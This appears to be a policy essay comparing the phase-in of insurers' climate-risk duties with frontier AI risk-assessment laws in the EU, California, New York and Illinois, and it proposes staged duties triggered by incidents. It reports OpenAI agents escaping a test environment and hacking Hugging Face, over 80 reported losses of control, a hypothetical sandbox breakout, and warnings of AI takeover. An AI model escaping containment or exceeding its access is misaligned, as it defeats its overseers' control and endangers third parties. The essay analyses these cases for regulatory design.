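Providers can choose whether to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Under Article 55(2), a signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and under Article 101 it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But only harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, create a legal presumption of compliance. A signatory could therefore follow the code and still, in principle, lose a dispute about Article 55.

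If Meta offers a model above the threshold in the EU, it has the same duties under Article 55 as the signatories, but it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. EIOPA's opinion placed no such burden on supervisors that disregarded it.

### The statute came before the code

The EU issued guidance to insurers before it made the law, but for AI developers it adopted the duty first, in 2024, and left the detail to a code that did not yet exist. The Council gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day AI companies announced their Seoul commitments, so the legislators could not have learned from how the companies kept them.

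The duties for model providers applied from 2 August 2025, 23 days after the code appeared. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The legislators delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, so for a year the duties were binding but the Commission could not fine companies for neglecting them.

This order risks leaving companies with a legal duty and no official guidance on how to meet it, as happened with insurers' sustainability risk plans. The code was more than two months late, but Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the delay lasted past 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found the code inadequate. Article 44 of Solvency II contains no such fallback.

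Voluntary practice did influence the AI rules. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so the code's drafters had working examples of thresholds and safeguards. But they had no broad survey of how companies applied them, like EIOPA's survey of insurers.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers (Article 91), evaluate their models (Article 92), and order them to correct problems or withdraw a model from the market (Article 93). Under Article 101, it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving false information or refusing access to a model.

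The powers arrived soon after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The law may be partly to blame, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although Article 55 mentions risks from development. It is therefore unclear how far the Act covers an attack during internal testing.

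In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Another set went to more than thirty companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. The duty to publish that summary is separate from Article 55 and much easier to check, so it is discouraging that so many companies had not met it.

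*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about their incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also reports that three civil society groups, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had published an open letter. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

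The second of these claims helps determine who is covered, because a company that understates its training compute could appear to fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. Checking test results requires people who can repeat the tests. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to examine a few models closely, but it is hardly enough to examine every significant update from every provider.

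### State laws in the US

No federal statute overrides state AI laws, although a bill pending in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could limit them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one core template. Connecticut has used the same thresholds, but for whistleblower protections. The table compares the three main state laws with Article 55:

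| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue for the full duties | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
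| Main assessment duty | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | The same, with a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

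The states define the risk more precisely than the EU defines "material" for insurers. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California's definition is almost the same.

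The large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a model poses such a risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer publishes a summary of its assessments when it releases a new model. In California and Illinois, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's rules may miss these risks, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

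**Smaller developers.** Suppose a start-up with $200 million of revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In the EU it must carry out the full Article 55 assessment. In California it must publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but it does not have to have a framework or publish a risk assessment. Training compute is at least related to what a model can do, whereas the revenue test is as poor a guide to danger as the premium limit that exempts Valley, the flood-prone mutual, from climate scenarios.

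**Penalties.** A hypothetical company with $20 billion of turnover would face a maximum fine of $600 million in the EU, and $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover, for one violation in California. The state penalties would still be substantial if a court found many violations, and they are fairly simple to apply because a company can be penalised for not following its own framework.

That rule also gives companies a reason to promise little. A large developer in California can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. SB 53 was already in effect when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law requires a company to follow only its current framework.

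New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the original text before any developer had to comply with it. The bill also includes a section on rulemaking authority, and Hochul announced a new oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. New York could therefore add detail without passing another law, as the Commission can at Level 2.

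Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. The auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety, may have no financial interest in the developer, and may not receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so it could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without establishing whether its thresholds were sensible.

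### Evidence of compliance

Nobody has published a review of compliance with these laws comparable to EIOPA's two exercises with insurers. The internal-use summaries go to state agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly anonymised reports on critical incidents in 2027, and Illinois will start in 2029.

The most detailed public allegations about a company's conduct come from the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.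 Bonta's office also said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

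The suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, are much older and broader than SB 53. The ECB similarly used banks' general risk management duties against Abanca. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though the court could count differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could matter far more.

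The Hugging Face attack may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. The attack could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, or if it caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to make developers monitor models for such break-ins during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

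## How could duties to assess frontier AI risk be phased in?

For insurers, the move from guidance to a legal duty took nearly six years. The steps included expectations for supervisors, guidance with worked examples, monitoring, a short core duty, an exemption and plans for detailed standards. Each could have a counterpart for frontier AI, but the order would have to change because AI developers in much of the world still have no binding duty to assess their risks. Insurers already had one when EIOPA published its opinion in 2021.

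### A binding principle first

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a detailed case for phasing in AI duties. They distinguish principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure", from rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The researchers recommend that policymakers start with binding principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Policymakers would then add more rules as good practice emerges.

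Insurance followed much the same path, counting from 2016, when Solvency II first applied. It began with a principle, the general duty to assess long-term risks. EIOPA's opinion then explained that duty, and Article 45a turned part of it into a rule. The equivalent first step for AI is therefore a law requiring developers to assess severe risks. The EU and California have taken this step, but the US federal government has not. According to Tam's *United States*, several bipartisan bills in Congress would require measures such as independent audits and tests before release, but none has become law.

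The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. Schuett and colleagues accept that if these are wrong, more rules might be better from the start. They point out that US nuclear regulation largely developed in the opposite order, beginning with concrete rules from the regulator's own experts and moving towards principles later.

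The most fragile assumption is that the regulator can judge companies' practices, because it can judge only what it can see and understand. A regulator with few specialists and no access to models might enforce a crude rule better than a sophisticated principle.

### Telling supervisors what to expect

EIOPA's opinion gave national supervisors a common set of questions to ask. An AI regulator could likewise publish what it will look for in a developer's safety framework, such as which decisions the risk assessment must inform and what evidence would justify calling a risk acceptable.

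New York is building the capacity to do this. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state's new AI oversight office, DIGIT, will review companies' frameworks with help from a research centre at Binghamton University. The centre, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will also evaluate advanced models.

Such expectations have little effect if the supervisor has no powers. EIOPA wrote to authorities that could already read an insurer's ORSA and order it to improve. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of a power to stop them. An office without these powers could publish good expectations and still depend on companies' goodwill, as under the Seoul commitments.

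Legislators should therefore give the regulator access powers before it publishes its expectations, or at the same time. Once it has those powers, its task is easier than EIOPA's in one respect, because so few companies train frontier models that a single team could read all their assessments.

### Showing what a good assessment looks like

Article 45a has five short paragraphs, and EIOPA's 2022 practical guidance runs to 140 pages, according to Lieve Lowet. Insurers had asked for much of this help, and the guidance used examples of invented companies to show them how to turn a flood map into a figure in an ORSA.

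For AI, the worked example could be a safety case, which Schuett and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe. A regulator could publish one for an invented model that the developer sells through its own servers and another for a model that the developer uses only internally. A third, for a model that fails, might be the most useful, because companies' frameworks seldom specify which result would make them stop.

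Developers might copy an example published by the regulator without thinking about their own models. Insurers raised a similar worry about EIOPA's optional examples. If the regulator published the exact tests, developers could also train their models to pass them. The regulator can reduce both problems by publishing the reasoning and keeping the test questions secret.

Guidance for frontier AI would also have different main readers. Small insurers needed guidance because they lacked expertise, but frontier developers usually know more about their models than the regulator does. Worked examples would be at least as useful to auditors and officials as to developers, because auditors and officials have to recognise weak arguments even when a company presents them confidently.

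### Measuring before the duty starts

EIOPA surveyed insurers before it published its opinion, which gave it a baseline for judging later progress. But its second survey covered a much narrower group of firms.

AI regulators could avoid this weakness by including every frontier developer each time. Before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, they could record a few facts about each recent model:

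- whether the developer tested it before using it internally
- whether an outside evaluator had enough access to test it properly
- whether any result delayed or changed a decision

Repeating the survey every six months would show whether practice had changed. Some of the data may soon exist anyway, because California's SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that this evidence can inform later laws and so ease an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. The approach of trusting companies but verifying their claims comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

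The EU has begun to monitor the technology itself. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its advisory forum. That review alone would not show whether companies' risk assessments were any good.

The survey should also check how well earlier assessments predicted what went wrong, because more assessments would not necessarily mean more safety if each new model is more dangerous than the last. Suppose developers report twenty serious incidents in a year, and their assessments had described the causes of only four. Even if every company had filed on time, the assessments would have missed the causes of 80% of the incidents.

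### What belongs in the statute

The legislators put the temperatures and the three-year limit for climate scenarios in the directive itself, so insurers must follow them whatever EIOPA or the Commission does next. They left much of the content of sustainability risk plans to technical standards, which the Commission then shelved. Anything an AI duty cannot do without should therefore be in the statute:

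- which developers must assess their models
- which harms they must consider at a minimum
- which decisions they may not take without an assessment
- the longest permitted gap between assessments
- a duty to compare earlier assessments with what actually happened
- the regulator's right to see the results and test the model

Legislators writing in 2026 cannot know which technique or capability will matter most in 2029, so a detailed list of tests could soon be useless. But the items above would stay relevant for longer, because mass deaths will still be a harm in 2029 and a company will still have to decide whether to release a model.

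Numerical thresholds are harder to set, as the 2°C limit shows. A statute could set a starting value, such as an amount of computing power used in training, and let the regulator change it after a public consultation. If the regulator never acted, the starting value would still apply.

An AI law would also need a maximum interval much shorter than three years, as well as assessments tied to particular decisions. In New York, for example, the RAISE Act requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and current official guidance requires quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

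The duty to learn from experience is more useful for AI than for climate. Insurers may wait decades to see whether a flood projection was right, but a developer may discover within weeks that a model behaves differently in use than it did in tests. Article 45a places this duty on the insurer, and it should apply to the regulator too. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California's government has proposed a version for emergencies, in which the state would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance after ordering a model to shut down. Serious near misses should also trigger the duty, because waiting for a shutdown would waste most of the evidence.

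### Exempting by hazard

Revenue thresholds in US state laws exempt some developers regardless of what their models can do, much as the size test exempts Valley, the small insurer with a severe flood risk.

Anthropic has suggested a broader financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's policy framework would apply to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a company that spends heavily on research but sells little, though it would still miss a start-up that trained a very capable model on a smaller budget.

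A hazard test would instead depend on what the model can do, what systems it can reach and whether the developer could recall it. Hazard is far harder to check than revenue, because a developer can't know how dangerous a model is until somebody assesses it. A pure hazard test therefore seems to require the same assessment it is supposed to exempt some developers from.

Article 45a contains most of a solution, because it requires every insurer to do the materiality assessment but only some to go on to scenarios. Every developer above a modest computing threshold could likewise run a short, standard set of tests. If the results were alarming, the developer would have to carry out a full assessment, whatever its size. Otherwise it would have no further duties for that model. The regulator would have to set the tests and the pass mark, because insurers that set their own standards of materiality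 reached very uneven conclusions.

A small developer would still face a cost and might cope less well with vague duties than a company worth billions. Schuett and colleagues rely partly on developers being large enough to handle uncertainty. That is a reason to give small developers clear rules and perhaps free testing, but a developer's small size does not make a dangerous model safer.

### Adding detail without waiting for it

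Detailed rules may still be useful despite what happened to the insurers' standards. In November 2025, about a month after the Commission's postponement letter, the European Banking Authority published its final guidelines for banks on environmental scenario analysis. These guidelines did not need the Commission's approval. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA publishes final guidelines on environmental scenario analysis under CRD VI* (2025), the authority had simplified them in response to feedback.

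Regulators can specify some AI duties in more detail than others. Schuett and colleagues thought in 2024 that policymakers could already specify which information developers should report, and could adapt established practice for reporting ordinary software flaws. They thought security requirements could be moderately specific. They wanted requirements on preventing misuse and controlling training data to remain fairly abstract, because the best methods were still changing. A regulator could introduce detailed rules in that order, starting with reporting.

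California's government wants to go further. It proposes in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News, licensed bodies would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings. The legislature has not yet adopted any of these proposals.

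Private testers can adapt faster than a government office, but they need customers. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's expert panel suggests that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors so that companies no longer choose their own. The panel also wants the state to be able to revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence or expertise.

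Legislators can limit the damage from delayed standards by including a default in the statute. If the regulator has not published a standard by a set date, the statute could require developers to follow a recognised independent evaluator's current procedure until it does. Developers would then know what to do, and the duty would remain as strong even if the regulator missed its deadline.

### Where the comparison with insurance fails

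Insurers need authorisation to do business and were already reporting to supervisors, who could link the climate opinion to the existing ORSA and use their ordinary powers to follow it up. A company can generally train an AI model without a licence, so copying only the guidance stage would leave out most of what gave the guidance its force. In the EU, the AI Act provides some of the missing structure, but its coverage of internal development, where several recent incidents began, is limited.

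Insurers also had shared scientific scenarios from the NGFS and the IPCC, and their conclusions about materiality still varied widely. AI developers have no comparable set of scenarios linking a model's abilities to its effects on the world, and they would have to predict how companies and attackers will behave. Their assessments will probably vary even more if each developer writes its own scenarios.

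A regulator could reduce this variation by giving all developers the same few scenarios. For example, a model might escape its test environment, or criminals might steal a model and remove its safeguards. Each developer would have to explain what would happen, who would notice and how quickly it could stop the damage. This would make the answers easier to compare, although the scenarios would not have the scientific basis of a climate pathway.

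The third difference is who is harmed. An ORSA covers risks to the insurer, so the insurer has a strong reason to get it right, although its policyholders may be harmed too. A frontier AI assessment mainly covers harm to other people. Schuett and colleagues therefore expect market incentives to lead developers to invest too little in safety.

In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $30 billion expects a profit of $400 million from releasing a model. The model has a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. The company cannot lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most 0.5% of $30 billion, or $150 million. Its shareholders can therefore expect to gain at least $250 million from the release, while society as a whole has an expected net loss of $600 million, leaving aside the benefits to users.

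This incentive would remain even if the risk assessment were honest and competent. The incentive is a good reason for the public to decide how much risk is tolerable, rather than letting developers set their own thresholds as insurers do.

Mistakes may also be harder to reverse in frontier AI than in insurance. An insurer that writes a poor climate scenario in 2027 can usually improve it before most of the long-term risk arrives. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot get every copy back. The British committee therefore calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Developers have to complete a full assessment before deciding on such a release, even if other duties can start gradually.

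### How long is 69 months in AI?

Just over 69 months separate EIOPA's opinion of 19 April 2021 from the application of Article 45a on 30 January 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, estimates that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own, measured by the time they take a person, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length would double about 17 times in 69 months, making the tasks roughly 130,000 times longer. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, which Anthropic also gives, it would double about ten times, making them about 1,000 times longer.

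The same conversion gives a sense of how long other legal intervals are:

| Interval | Months | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOPA's opinion to Article 45a | 69 | 17.3 | 9.9 |
| Maximum gap between climate analyses | 36 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Final approval of the AI Act to the Commission's enforcement powers over models | 26 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| British consultation on climate expectations to the final text | 7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
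| One quarter | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The four-month doubling rate is recent, so the 17 doublings are not an estimate of what happened between 2021 and 2027. Even recent progress has been uneven. According to Anthropic, its best models could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second.

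The calculation is not a forecast either. After another 17 doublings from twelve hours, a task would take one person nearly 800 years of full-time work, and it is unclear what such a task would be or how anyone would test it. METR, which runs the measurements, could establish only that one model from 2026 could work for "at least" 16 hours, because the result was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Anthropic also accepts that the trend might flatten, for example because of limits on chips or energy, though it considers this unlikely.

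Task length is also a poor measure of danger, so a law does not become obsolete each time METR's figure doubles. That figure is usually the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, mostly on software work. A model could give dangerous help with a weapon in a few minutes, while one that can work alone for a week might be harmless in most settings.

A three-year gap between assessments is tolerable for sea levels, but at either rate this measure would double at least five times in that period. A developer that assessed its models only every three years could release several generations in between.

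### A duty that grows with capability and incidents

A legislature could pass one law with several stages, each applying to a developer when a specified event occurs rather than on a fixed date. The stages and triggers below are invented, but several of the measures come from published proposals.

| Stage | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The developer trains or substantially upgrades a model above a computing threshold | Run standard tests; report serious incidents and near misses |
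| Full assessment | The tests find a listed dangerous capability, or a model breaks out of a test environment but the developer contains it | Analyse common scenarios before wider internal use and before release; send the results to the regulator |
| Outside control | The model can carry out a listed attack without human help, or it enters an outside system without permission | Accept an evaluator assigned by the state; prove that shutdown works; wait before using the model to build its successor |
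| Halt | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Stop the model, subject to review by a court |

The waiting period responds to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build increasingly capable successors. Anthropic already requires a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can be used for research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. At the four-month rate, that is about half to three-quarters of a doubling, which is long enough for some testing but short by the standards of legislation.

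Proposals for a halt differ mainly in whether a judge or an official acts first. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Department of Commerce seek a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts. Under California's proposal, an official order would take effect at once and the developer could challenge it in court, but the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The Californian order is better suited to a model already out of control. Going to a judge first is safer for companies when the evidence is ambiguous and a few days' delay would do little harm.

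Suppose a developer called Heron, with $90 million of annual revenue, trains a model above the computing threshold in March 2028. In the standard tests, the model breaks into 9 of 40 simulated networks with human hints and none without. The limit for hacking with hints is five networks, so Heron must carry out a full assessment. Heron considers the scenario in which a model escapes its test environment but judges it very unlikely, because the environment has no internet connection.

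In May, an agent running on the model finds a badly configured server, reaches the internet and copies files from one of Heron's suppliers. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small, but Heron immediately moves to outside control. A state-assigned evaluator investigates, and for 60 days Heron may not use the model to build its successor.

The regulator then asks every developer that has reached the full assessment stage to check within 30 days whether its own test environments have the same weakness, so that other developers can improve their assessments. Heron returns to the full assessment stage after the evaluator confirms that it has fixed the server and that the model still cannot hack without help.

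Heron's revenue doesn't affect its duties in this example. A larger company with a harmless model would stay at the screening stage, much as Counsel, the legal expenses insurer, can avoid climate scenarios by showing that its exposure is immaterial.

Developers would have reasons to avoid the triggers. Heron could postpone its tests or tell its staff to keep quiet about the stolen files. The law would therefore need one fixed deadline. A developer that had used a model internally for a month without completing the standard tests would automatically move to a full assessment. The penalty for hiding an incident would also have to exceed the cost of the extra duties. CalMatters reports that California's panel wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would help expose concealment.

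The triggers could also be wrong. A limit of five networks might be too strict, or the tests might miss an important capability. The regulator would need to revise the triggers at least once a year, using incidents that assessments had failed to predict. A model could also jump several levels in a single training run, so it should go straight to the stage that matches its results.

### Should all the duties apply at once?

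Some experts think there is no time to phase duties in. In lectures included in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, warned that out-of-control AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if necessary. Many people disagree with his estimates, but if he is even roughly right, starting with two years of voluntary guidance would be reckless.

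This is a strong argument against copying the insurance timetable, but a weaker one against stages triggered by events. A legislature could pass the whole law at once, and developers whose models already met the criteria for outside control would have to comply as soon as it took effect. Only developers of less dangerous models would have more time. But Christiano's argument does favour low initial thresholds, because setting them too low causes unnecessary work, while setting them too high could allow a catastrophe.

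Applying every duty to every frontier developer immediately would be simpler and would leave fewer thresholds to manipulate. But it would require far more evaluators than now exist, and officials might spend their time on harmless models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also warn that this could entrench rules that do not work. These drawbacks seem acceptable for incident reports and regulators' access to models, which are useful whatever the main risk turns out to be. They are harder to justify for detailed test protocols.

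Keeping assessments voluntary would preserve the most flexibility and can sometimes produce quick results. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, and paused general releases of new frontier models. But one company's caution may mainly give its competitors a lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

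The insurance record only weakly supports a voluntary phase. Insurers' use of climate scenarios rose before the law applied, but they faced supervisors with real powers and had good reason to expect a law. AI companies under purely voluntary commitments face much less pressure and may lose far more by being cautious.

A law creates a different danger, that the regulator makes mistakes or abuses its power. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei's plan leaves open who controls the officials, and that rules for frontier companies let incumbents shut out newcomers. Court review and published reasons for each halt would partly address the first concern. Screening by hazard would help with the second, because a newcomer with a safe model would have only light duties. But those duties could still become a barrier if incumbents' staff wrote the tests, so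 the regulator would need enough experts of its own before it set the first pass mark.
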